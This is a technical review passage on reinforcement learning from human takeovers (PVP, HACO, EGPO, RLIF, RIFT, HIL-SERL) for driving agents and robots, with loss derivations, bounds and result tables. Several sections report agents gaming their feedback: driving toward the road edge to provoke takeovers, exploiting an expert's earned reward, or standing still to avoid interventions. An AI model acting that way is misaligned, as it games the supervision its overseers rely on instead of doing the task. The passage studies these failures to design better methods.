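The first term on the right is the conservative term, with the agent's proposal as the policy's action and the correction as the data's action. The constant 2 has no effect on learning, so PVP adds only the sum of squares to CQL.

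Without the squares, the loss keeps falling as the two values move apart. The term 2(q_n − q_h) is −4 when the values are +1 and −1, and −40 when they are +10 and −10. The TD loss limits q_h to some extent, but it can't limit q_n, which has no next state. With the squares, the loss has a minimum of 0 at +1 and −1 and rises to 162 at +10 and −10.

CQL normally uses a reward to tie its values to actual returns. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the expected value of the policy's actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value. PVP has no such guarantee because it has no reward to define a true value. When Peng and colleagues trained with the conservative loss alone, the values grew much larger, and the values of executed actions became harder to distinguish from those of the agent's proposals.

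### From EGPO and HACO to PVP

The same research group had used the conservative loss in two earlier methods. In the first, EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization), the supervisor was a trained network that reached its destination in 86% of test drives. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) let this network take over whenever it assigned the agent's action a probability below a threshold. They trained the agent on MetaDrive's task reward and applied the conservative loss to the steps the network controlled.

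Since the agent also collected the reward that the expert earned, it could score well by driving badly and leaving the work to the expert. To discourage this, EGPO limits the expected number of interventions per episode to a constant C. The agent maximises

task reward − λ · (interventions − C)

and the program raises λ when there are more interventions than C allows. The full method had a success rate of 0.85. Without the limit, the success rate was 0.00, because the agent drove straight at the edge of the road. Without the task reward, it was still 0.79, which suggested that takeovers alone might be enough to teach an agent to drive.

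HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization) followed up on that result. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the expert network with a person at a steering wheel and removed the task reward. HACO learns a proxy value from the conservative loss and a reward-free TD loss. It also rewards varied actions, to encourage exploration, and estimates the future cost of interventions with a second value function. The agent incurs this cost at the first step of each takeover:

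cost = 1 − cos(angle between a_n and a_h)

The cost is 0 if the agent and the supervisor choose actions in the same direction, such as steering left while accelerating, and 2 if they choose opposite actions. People often react late, and by then the agent may already be correcting itself, in which case the cost is low or 0.

Both parts of this design were necessary in HACO's experiments. With a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the agent learned to stay at the starting point. When takeovers had no cost, it drove toward the edge of the road to make the supervisor take over. The success rate was 0.00 in both cases, compared with 0.83 for the full method. The full method needed 8,316 human steps out of 30,000 and took about 50 minutes.

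The equations offer a possible explanation for the second failure. Let y be the TD target for a human step. Leaving aside the bonus for varied actions, HACO's loss for that step is

(q_h − y)² + q_n − q_h

HACO's loss is smallest when q_h = y + ½, as if every human step earned a reward of ½. HACO therefore has a weaker form of the incentive that ruined the plain reward, and the intervention cost has to counteract it. If PVP's two losses are weighted equally, their sum is smallest when q_h = (y + 1)/2, which can't exceed 1 unless y does.

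PVP has no separate intervention cost and no bonus for varied actions. On their project page, Peng and colleagues list the problems with HACO that they wanted to fix: the agent's jitter, its forgetting of earlier lessons, and its difficulty in learning actions that are rare but crucial. They compared the two methods in MetaDrive with three kinds of controls, using 40,000 training steps each time:

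| Controls | HACO: human steps | HACO: success rate | PVP: human steps | PVP: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 21,200 | 0.355 | 10,300 | 0.808 |
| Keyboard | 19,200 | 0.139 | 14,600 | 0.857 |
| Gamepad | 28,400 | 0.000 | 7,400 | 0.920 |

People tend to push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go. HACO's loss can keep raising the value of these extreme actions, so the agent quickly learns to steer and brake at full strength. This would explain why HACO got its worst result with the gamepad. PVP's loss raises the value of human actions only up to +1.

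HACO's scores in this comparison are far below the 0.83 in its own paper, which also used MetaDrive and a steering wheel. Differences between supervisors or implementations can apparently matter as much as the choice of method.

PVP also worked outside MetaDrive. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, it learned a driving task in 16 minutes. A human took 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. TD3 needed 300,000 steps and the game's reward to perform about as well.

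### Removing one part at a time

Peng and colleagues tested what TD learning contributes by training an agent in MetaDrive without it, on the labels alone. The success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220, although the supervisor was in control for almost as many steps (13,500 compared with 14,600). Labels at the takeovers were evidently not enough to teach the agent what to do elsewhere.

Adding MetaDrive's task reward to the TD loss didn't help either, and the success rate was 0.755. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward doesn't match what people want from a driver. A mismatch of scale may also contribute. At 36 km/h, a car covers a metre per step and earns a reward of about 1, so its discounted rewards add up to nearly 100 over a long drive at γ = 0.99, while the labels pull the values of the same actions toward 1.

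They tested more variants in CARLA:

| Variant | Human steps | Share of route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Task reward added | 4,400 | 0.79 | 0.467 |
| No balanced sampling | 2,800 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| No data from the agent's own driving | 4,200 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Original conservative loss | 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.266 |
| Stochastic policy | 12,300 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

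The variant without the agent's own data shows that steps without an intervention were useful even though they had no labels. They provided examples of one state leading to another, which the value network needs to carry values backward.

The stochastic policy used nearly twice as many human steps as the full method and still did worst. Supervisors reported that this agent often swerved from side to side, which made it hard for them to react when the agent suddenly headed off the road. But a deterministic policy doesn't always help, since HACO's success rate in CARLA fell from 0.40 to 0.20 when Peng and colleagues made its policy deterministic.

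The order of the variants is less certain than it looks in the table. Peng and colleagues give a spread for the runs they repeated, and only the full method has one in this table, so each variant was probably run once, with one supervisor. The supervisors also intervened much less in some variants than in others. Without balanced sampling, the agent received fewer than half as many corrections as in the full method, which may explain part of its lower score. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the CARLA tests used the same town as the training.

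### What PVP asks of the supervisor

PVP assumes that the supervisor always demonstrates a desirable action and pays attention throughout. It also requires a task that a person can perform, which rules out tasks such as directly controlling every joint of a many-legged robot. Peng and colleagues combined it only with TD3 and DQN.

They put a limit on how often the car does something undesirable during training. Let κ be the probability, per step, that the agent chooses an undesirable action and the supervisor fails to intervene. Let ε be the probability that the supervisor's own action is undesirable, and ψ the intervention rate. The discounted number of undesirable actions is then at most

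(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

With κ and ε both at 1%, an intervention rate of 37% and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.37. Doubling ε raises the limit to 1.74, while doubling κ raises it to 2.37. Missed interventions raise the limit more because the supervisor's own errors add to it only while the supervisor is driving. The limit applies to training under supervision and does not cover how the agent drives alone.

Even an attentive supervisor may not set a perfect example. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who stays behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be better. An agent trained with PVP would learn to do the same. The paper's method starts with a version of PVP that learns a probability distribution over values, with the labels +1 and −1 as before. In a second phase, another policy learns from a task reward without human help, and the system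 switches between the two policies according to its confidence in each. This allows the agent to improve on its supervisor, but someone must again specify a reward.

### PVP on physical robots

PVP's experiments all took place in simulators and games. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted it for two physical robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the two buffers, the labels, the reward-free TD loss and the balanced sampling. The main change is an additional cloning term in the loss for the policy:

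policy loss = −E[Q(s,a)] − E[log π(a_h|s)]

The first term trains the policy to choose actions with high values, as in PVP. The second, a cloning term that applies only to human steps, trains it to reproduce the corrections. In PVP, the corrections reach the policy only through the value network, so errors in that network can lead the policy to choose bad actions. The cloning term keeps the policy close to what the supervisor did.

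The robots choose an action five times per second, and the program updates both networks after each action. It uses batches of 1,024 steps from each buffer, whereas PVP in MetaDrive used 100 steps across both buffers. The policy receives the last five observations, which cover about a second and show how things are moving. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, which the robot's built-in controller converts into motor commands.

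In the first task, *safe navigation*, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people. Its only input was colour and depth images from a camera, and its network had no prior training. In the second task, *human following*, each robot had to stay about four metres behind a person in an empty parking lot. Perception was easier here because existing software located the person in the image, and the policy received only the position and size of a box around them.

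Training took 2,000 steps per task, or about seven minutes of human supervision. With delays from the hardware and the computation, each session was over within 15 minutes. The team then ran 20 trials of each test and compared PVP4Real with a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. The delivery robot had these success rates:

| Test | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
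| Corridor: moving straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Corridor: a person walking nearby | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Following: straight line | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following: left curve | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Following: right curve | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Following: sudden stop | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial of the five person-following tests, including a sharp turn that the person had never made during training. The cloned policy failed that turn every time. The demonstrations rarely included moments when the person was about to leave the robot's view, so the cloned policy couldn't recover after losing sight of them. In the corridor, the cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall.

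With PVP4Real, the supervisor could correct the robot in those situations. But HG-DAgger and other interactive imitation methods also allow such corrections, and the team didn't test any of them on the robots. It also didn't test PVP4Real on the robots without the value network or without the cloning term. The physical trials show that a person can train a robot this way in a quarter of an hour, but they can't show how much the proxy values contributed.

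The simulated tests come closer to answering that question. In MetaDrive, a trained network took over whenever it gave the agent's action a probability below 5%. Over eight repetitions, PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP. It also completed the task more often than EIL and HACO, with less help from the network. The comparison with PVP suggests that the cloning term reduces the supervisor's work, at least when the supervisor is a program that responds immediately and consistently.

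## Can the moment of intervention serve as the reward?

PVP's labels depend on what the supervisor did during a takeover, so poor corrections teach the agent to drive poorly. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) bases its reward only on whether a takeover happened. Luo and colleagues give the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid actions that prompt the supervisor to step in. Corrections earn no reward of their own, so in principle the agent can become better at the task than its supervisor.

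### How the penalty reaches the mistake

In the simulated drive with 200 agent steps and 30 human steps, step 200 gets −1 and the other 229 steps get 0. All 230 go into the replay buffer, and an off-policy algorithm trains on them with the usual TD update. No reward is positive, so the highest possible value is 0. Q(s,a) is the negative of the expected discounted number of interventions.

Suppose that by step 200 the car was already heading off the road, and any action the agent took then would lead to a takeover. All of those actions end up with a value of −1. The TD update then gives −0.99 to the action at step 199 that led there. If step 199 was also too late, the action at step 198 gets −0.98. The penalty moves back until it reaches a step where a different action would have prevented the takeover. EIL approximates this with a fixed window, while RLIF can find the step from data if the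 agent has tried the alternatives.

In PVP, the value of the step before a takeover rises to almost +1 once the agent has learned the correction. In RLIF it stays near −1, so the agent still has a reason to keep away from the edge after it has learned to recover. RLIF also removes the incentive to misbehave to trigger a takeover, because each takeover brings a single reward of −1, however long it lasts, and no positive reward.

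The corrections still serve as data about where the supervisor's actions lead. They have a built-in advantage over the agent's actions because nobody interrupts the supervisor, so a human step never receives the −1 directly. But a clumsy correction can get a low value if it leaves the car where the agent soon needs help again.

For learning, Luo and colleagues use RLPD, an existing algorithm that combines older data with new experience. It builds on SAC and uses several value networks to make its estimates more reliable. In the simulations, it made 1 to 15 updates per new step, depending on the task. They did not modify RLPD, since RLIF changes only the rewards in the data.

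### A supervisor who judges better than they act

Luo and colleagues simulate a supervisor who notices mistakes better than they fix them, much as someone who can't parallel park may still see that a learner is about to hit the kerb. The supervisor acts according to a policy π_exp, which may be poor, but judges actions with a *reference value function* Q_ref, which belongs to another policy, π_ref.

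With a_h for the supervisor's action and a_n for the agent's, the probability of an intervention is

β, if Q_ref(s,a_h) > Q_ref(s,a_n) + δ

1 − β, otherwise

The threshold δ is the loss the supervisor tolerates before stepping in, and β, typically 0.95, is how reliably they follow the rule. If δ is 1 and the supervisor's action is worth 80, an agent's action worth 78 leads to an intervention 95% of the time, and one worth 79.5 does so 5% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that a relative threshold worked well in their experiments. The simulated supervisor usually intervened when the agent's action was worth less than 97% of the supervisor's.

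An acceptable action therefore has an expected reward of −0.05, and an unacceptable one −0.95. False alarms lower the values of all acceptable actions equally, so they don't change which of them the agent prefers. The theory only requires β to be above 0.5.

The rule compares the agent's action with what the supervisor would do, not with the best possible action. If the supervisor's own choice is as bad as the agent's, there is no gap between the two, so the supervisor usually doesn't intervene, even if Q_ref is perfect.

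### What the bound promises

Luo and colleagues compare RLIF with DAgger through the performance each could lose relative to an optimal policy. Let V* be the value of the optimal policy under the true task reward, averaged over starting states, and let V_ref and V_exp be the values of π_ref and π_exp. Their bounds are

RLIF's loss ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger's loss ≤ (V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

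Here ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy chooses a different action from the supervisor's policy or, for RLIF, from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. Each disagreement causes a loss of at most δ, because the supervisor would step in if the loss were larger. The expected loss per step is therefore at most δε, and the discounted losses add up to at most δε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δε/(1 − γ). This term resembles uεT in the original DAgger guarantee, with δ as the loss from a mistake and 1/(1 − γ) as the length of the task.

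The two bounds differ in their first term. DAgger copies the supervisor's actions, so its first term depends on how well the supervisor performs. RLIF's first term depends on how well the better of the two policies performs, and that may be the policy behind the supervisor's judgement.

If the task reward is between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. Take V* = 100, a good judge with V_ref = 95, a poor driver with V_exp = 40, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05. The shared term is 1 × 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the bounds are

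RLIF: min(5, 60) + 5 = 10

DAgger: 60 + 5 = 65

These numbers show how the formulas work, but the theorem's assumptions rule them out. The theorem assumes that both π_ref and π_exp are optimal under the intervention reward, meaning that neither would provoke avoidable interventions. Its proof uses a stricter supervisor than the simulations do, one who objects whenever the agent falls more than δ short of either policy. The learned policy's value is therefore within 5 of both V_ref and V_exp, so those two can be at most 10 apart. With V_ref = 95, the supervisor's own policy would have to be worth at least 85, and DAgger's bound would be at most 20. The theorem therefore can't explain how an agent could far surpass a very weak supervisor, which is the situation RLIF was designed for.

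Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but they compare upper limits on the losses, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The definition of ε also counts any difference between two actions, however small. With continuous steering, two policies almost never choose exactly the same angle, so ε would be close to 1. The shared term in the example would then be about 100, and neither bound would guarantee anything.

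### Results with simulated supervisors

Luo and colleagues first tested the idea in a six-by-six grid, where the agent had to follow a particular route from one corner to the opposite one. The program could compute values exactly, which avoided neural network errors. After 20 rounds of five supervised attempts each, the agent's policy matched the optimal one along the route without ever receiving the task reward.

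The main tests used three standard control tasks. In Pen, a robotic hand with 24 controllable joints turns a pen to a target position. In Walker, a two-legged robot must walk forward, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward. Each agent started with expert demonstrations (50 for Pen and Hopper, 10 for Walker), with every reward set to 0. It then made five attempts in each of 100 rounds under a simulated supervisor.

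The supervisors varied in skill. Pen scores are success rates in per cent. In the other tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert's performance. The third column shows results for the value-based supervisor described above, and the fourth for one who intervened at random.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
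| Pen | about 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| **Pen, average** | | **77.8** | **35.1** | **54.0** |
| Walker | about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker | about 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| **Walker, average** | | **103.8** | **67.1** | **36.8** |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 |
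| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
| **Hopper, average** | | **108.5** | **90.9** | **48.7** |

With value-based interventions, RLIF's scores in Walker and Hopper hardly depended on how well the supervisor could do the task. HG-DAgger's scores fell sharply as the supervisor got worse. Cloning the initial demonstrations, without any interventions, scored 54.1 in Pen, 44.5 in Walker and 64.8 in Hopper. On average, HG-DAgger scored no higher in any of the three tasks, so copying weak supervisors could undo what the agent had learned from good demonstrations.

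RLIF did not score highest in every comparison. When the strongest Walker supervisor took over at random for 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger reached 112.7, slightly above RLIF's 109.0. RLIF's tolerance of poor supervisors is of little use when most of the data comes from an excellent one.

Randomly timed takeovers carry no information about mistakes, yet some agents trained with them still did well. This may be because only the agent's own actions can come just before a takeover, so even random penalties teach it to prefer the supervisor's actions. The method would then work somewhat like imitation. The Walker scores fit this explanation, since they follow the supervisor's skill closely, from 106.5 down to 19.1. Hopper fits less well, since the agent scored 103.9 with a supervisor who scored about 40.

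### How good must the judge be?

The supervisors in the main results differed in how well they acted, but in Walker they all judged with a value function from a near-optimal policy. Luo and colleagues repeated the Walker test with worse judges, which they trained on data from weaker walkers:

| Supervisor's own score | Judge from a walker scoring about 10 | About 60 | About 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
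| about 110 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| about 20 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

With the poorest judge and the weakest supervisor, RLIF scored 33.6, less than cloning the initial demonstrations. The score of 102.9 depends on a supervisor who can barely walk but recognises good walking almost perfectly. People may come close to this in some tasks, such as judging whether a peg is going into a hole, but the simulations assume this gap between skill and judgement.

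This also makes the comparison with HG-DAgger uneven. The supervisors for the DAgger methods intervened either at random or when the agent's action differed enough from their own. They didn't use the reference value function, so RLIF both received better-timed interventions and learned from them differently.

The choice of algorithm also seems to matter. A baseline that used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, IQL, with value-based interventions averaged only 43.3 in Pen, 38.5 in Walker and 26.9 in Hopper.

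### Two tasks on a real robot arm

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a robot arm with seven joints. The arm received camera images and chose an action ten times a second. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse and handed back control by letting go. Each task started with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations.

In the first task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. Training took about 20 minutes, including computation and resetting the scene. In the second task, the arm had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. After seven rounds, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. A program can't easily score how well a cloth has unfolded, so this task suits a reward that comes from a person watching.

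Luck could explain part of the result over only twenty attempts, since an arm with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The tests show that a person's takeovers can train an arm to do short tasks from images, but not that the operator followed the model with β and δ, because nobody can observe a person's reference value function.

### What stops the agent from standing still?

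If the supervisor steps in only when something goes wrong, an agent can earn the highest return possible in RLIF, a reward of 0 at every step, by doing nothing, because it then can't steer into a wall. HACO's car had already learned to stay put when every takeover carried the same penalty.

RLIF's supervisor model is supposed to prevent this because Q_ref measures long-run success, including progress. Standing still delays success, so it should be worth less than the supervisor's action and lead to an intervention, provided the loss from standing still exceeds δ.

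It may not. Suppose that a car's current state is worth 95 under the reference policy, that the supervisor's action is also worth 95, and that a car standing still for one step stays in the same state and earns no task reward. Then

Q_ref(s, stand still) = 0 + 0.99 × 95 = 94.05

The gap is 0.95, just below the threshold δ = 1 from the worked example, so the supervisor usually doesn't intervene. Each later step is the same, so apart from false alarms, the car can stand there indefinitely without a penalty. The 97% rule in the experiments would tolerate an even larger loss, 2.85.

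Q_ref is the value of taking one action and then following the reference policy, so each pause looks like only a short delay. To catch the stalling, the supervisor would need a threshold below (1 − γ)V_ref (0.95 here) or would have to track how long the car has stood still. Real people seem to track the time, since the takeovers in *Q-OIL* followed stretches of stalled progress.

The bound doesn't rule out the same failure. A car that never moves disagrees with the reference policy in every state, so ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Setting ε to 0.05, as the worked example does, assumes that the agent has already learned to do nearly everything the reference policy does. In practice, the demonstrations in the buffer may help the agent find useful behaviour, but they don't add a penalty for standing still.

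### When avoiding interventions is not enough

A supervisor who watches only for danger doesn't penalize the agent for failing to finish the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa tested this with a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026). Their artificial supervisor stopped the attempt whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. In a running task with value-based interventions, another RLIF agent bounced up and down and moved forward only slowly.

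Their analysis considers all the policies that cause the fewest possible interventions. Only the optimal policy remains if the supervisor objects to every action that differs from the optimal one. But if the supervisor objects to just one action in one state, many policies remain, and most of them may be useless. All of them earn the same intervention reward. SAC and algorithms built on it also reward varied actions, so RLIF favours the most random behaviour within this set. The lander experiments are consistent with the analysis, since RLIF did well when the threshold for intervening was strict and worse as it became more lenient.

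Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which keeps the intervention penalty but also penalises the agent for moving away from an earlier policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations:

expected discounted sum of −φ(s,a) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here φ(s,a) is the probability of an intervention, π₀ is the earlier policy, KL measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the earlier policy's, and ω sets the weight given to that difference. The earlier policy supplies the information about the task that the interventions leave out. RIFT's lander avoided the stops and landed.

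RIFT was also less affected by delayed interventions, which put the penalty on the wrong step. With a delay of 32 steps, RLIF's success rate on the lander fell from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. But RIFT needs an earlier policy that contains something useful. When Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT a policy that had learned only from the intervention reward and landed in nearly half its attempts, further training barely changed the result.

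The supervisors in these tests were all programs that could only stop the attempt, so the agents had no corrections to learn from, unlike those in the original RLIF experiments. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original setup. People decided when to intervene while a simulated robot arm learned to open a cabinet, and a trained network supplied the corrections. For about 3,000 steps, RLIF with its original reward did about as well as a version that also received rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. After that it quickly got worse, because it was learning mainly to avoid interventions.

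In their own method, Zhang and colleagues keep the −1 penalty before an intervention but add a reward of +10 for completing the task, so an agent that stands still to avoid one penalty gives up a much larger reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) also combines an intervention penalty with a reward for success. It spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last step. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

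RLIF's lead author also worked on a system that uses a task reward, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The robot gets a positive reward only when an image classifier, trained for each task, recognises that the robot has finished. The supervisor's corrections serve as training data. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots reached near-perfect success rates on tasks such as assembling parts of a computer motherboard. A robot that stands still gets no reward, but someone has to collect examples and train a classifier before each new task.

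## Do value methods need less human effort than imitation?

Value methods did better than imitation methods in the experiments that introduced PVP. Peng and colleagues compared PVP with HACO, their group's earlier value method, and with two imitation methods, HG-DAgger and IWR. In MetaDrive, PVP's supervisors spent the least time in control and its agent drove best. Later comparisons, some from other laboratories, are less favourable to value methods.

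### Driving in MetaDrive

People supervised each agent through a keyboard:

| Method | Total steps | Human steps | Intervention rate | Crashes in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 76% | 56 | 0.045 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 79% | 52 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 48% | 130 | 0.139 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 37% | 77 | 0.857 |

The agents took their tests in 50 scenes that were not part of the training. Human drivers had a success rate of 0.97.

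The standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached a success rate of at most 0.82 after a million steps, with at least 1,740 crashes. Three algorithms designed to limit crashes still had between 1,840 and 11,640 crashes, with success rates from 0.21 to 0.73.

The human steps and success rates in the table are related. Someone who supervises a poor agent has to keep driving, so IWR's 79% intervention rate partly reflects how slowly its agent improved. It would be fairer to compare how many human steps each method needs to reach the same success rate. The table doesn't allow that comparison, because neither imitation method came close to a success rate of 0.857 before its run ended.

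HG-DAgger's score is surprisingly low. An agent cloned from 30,000 steps of ordinary human driving had a success rate of 0.073, and HG-DAgger's agent did no better, even though its supervisors drove for 39,000 steps, or 65 minutes.

### Driving in CARLA

In CARLA, supervisors used a steering wheel and each run lasted 24,000 steps:

| Method | Human steps | Intervention rate | Share of route completed | Success rate |
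|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 28% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| IWR | 5,700 | 24% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| PVP | 6,600 | 28% | 0.92 | 0.73 |

PVP's agent again drove best, but this time its supervisors were in control for 16% more steps than IWR's and 38% more than HACO's. The additional corrections may explain part of its lead.

The imitation methods also came much closer to PVP than they had in MetaDrive. PVP's success rate of 0.73 varied by about 0.08 between runs, and IWR's 0.60 probably comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the gap. Chance is less likely to explain PVP's lead in the share of the route completed. Imitation may have done better in CARLA because it was tested in the same town it was trained in, or because a steering wheel produces smoother corrections than a keyboard, but Peng and colleagues tested neither explanation.

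### An imitation method overtakes PVP

Two years later, Cai and colleagues, whose team included two of PVP's developers, compared several methods in MetaDrive after only 10,000 steps. One was PPL, their imitation method that copies each correction into the states the agent was heading for. The comparison also included ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, in which the agent decides when to call the supervisor. Cai and colleagues carried out the comparison with human supervisors and again with a trained network in their place:

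| Method | Human steps | Success rate with people | Network's steps | Success rate with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 0.76 | 1,200 | 0.80 |
| PVP | 4,900 | 0.46 | 2,500 | 0.56 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 0.45 | 2,900 | 0.49 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 0.36 | 3,200 | 0.41 |
| IWR | 5,200 | 0.23 | 2,700 | 0.33 |
| HACO | 6,300 | 0.11 | 2,600 | 0.36 |
| EIL | 6,900 | 0.01 | 3,900 | 0.11 |

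With the network as supervisor, PPL's run lasted only 6,000 steps. With human supervisors, PPL used 41% fewer human steps than PVP and had a much higher success rate. Each method had five training runs, and the gap between the two methods is several times larger than chance variation between runs would produce. ThriftyDAgger matched PVP's success rate with a third fewer human steps.

PPL's human supervisors could see the agent's predicted path on the screen, which may have helped them. But the display can't explain PPL's lead when the network was the supervisor, because the network took over by the same rule for every method, and that rule already used the predicted path.

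In both PPL and PVP, a correction affects what the agent learns about states where nobody made that correction. This similarity may matter more than the difference between imitation and values. PPL copies the correction forward into predicted states, while PVP's TD updates carry its value back to earlier states in the drive. Both methods did much worse when their developers removed this step.

An imitation method that spreads each correction can therefore beat a value method, but not all such methods do. EIL extends each takeover to the steps before it and still came last. Its original tests used preset manoeuvres, so the continuous steering in MetaDrive may have put it at a disadvantage.

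The short runs favour methods that learn quickly, so the comparison at 10,000 steps can't show which method would be ahead after longer training. In the earlier gamepad experiment, PVP reached 0.92 after 40,000 steps, well above PPL's 0.76 after 10,000, although PVP used 7,400 human steps.

Run length also changes the intervention rate. PVP's rate was 49% over 10,000 steps and 19% over 40,000, in the same simulator and with the same kind of controller. If the supervisors in the two studies behaved alike, about two thirds of the human steps in the longer run came in the first 10,000 steps. Each step that a competent agent drives alone lowers the rate, so rates are comparable only between runs of similar length.

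### Which agents were tiring to supervise?

The five participants who rated stress for Peng and colleagues also rated compliance and performance, again from 1 to 5. They were students with driving licences and video game experience. Each completed at least ten successful practice drives before the experiments, and the order of the methods was random.

| Question | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
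| Compliance: does the agent do what you intend? | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Performance: does it learn fast and drive well? | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Stress: how relaxed were you? (higher is better) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

HACO was the most stressful method to supervise, even though its supervisors in the keyboard experiment drove much less than those for HG-DAgger or IWR. HACO's policy is stochastic, so the car jitters. Whenever the car twitches toward the edge of the road, the supervisor has almost no time to judge whether this is noise or the start of a real mistake. On a straight road in CARLA, where the steering should stay close to zero, HACO's steering became less stable as training went on. PVP's deterministic agent kept its lane much better.

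The questionnaire may have favoured PVP. Its examples of bad behaviour included agents that weave from side to side, forget what they have learned or never learn to accelerate, all faults that Peng and colleagues had designed PVP to fix. With only five participants, the difference between 4.5 and 4.7 for stress also means very little, so the ratings don't show that PVP was less tiring than IWR.

### HIL-SERL: interventions plus a task reward

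HIL-SERL is the robot system that Luo, Xu and colleagues trained with a success classifier instead of an intervention reward. Training works as follows:

1. The operator controls the robot remotely to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them judges whether the task is complete.
2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
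3. The robot practises and receives a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from.
4. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for new experience. The robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers.

A takeover itself earns no reward or penalty. If a correction is clumsy, the robot can learn from the task reward that another action works better. It also learns to finish quickly because later rewards count for less. A robot trained by imitation copies the operator's hesitations.

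Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, because this makes the estimated values too high. TD learning carries the reward for the operator's success back to the robot's actions before the takeover, including the mistakes that made it necessary.

For most tasks, they also trained HG-DAgger for the same number of episodes, with a similar number of interventions per episode. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of these tasks:

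| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fixing a cable in a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
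| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The published average for the imitation baseline is 49.7%, but this includes two tasks where the baseline was a policy cloned from demonstrations, without interventions. Over the ten tasks that used HG-DAgger as the baseline, the average is 54%.

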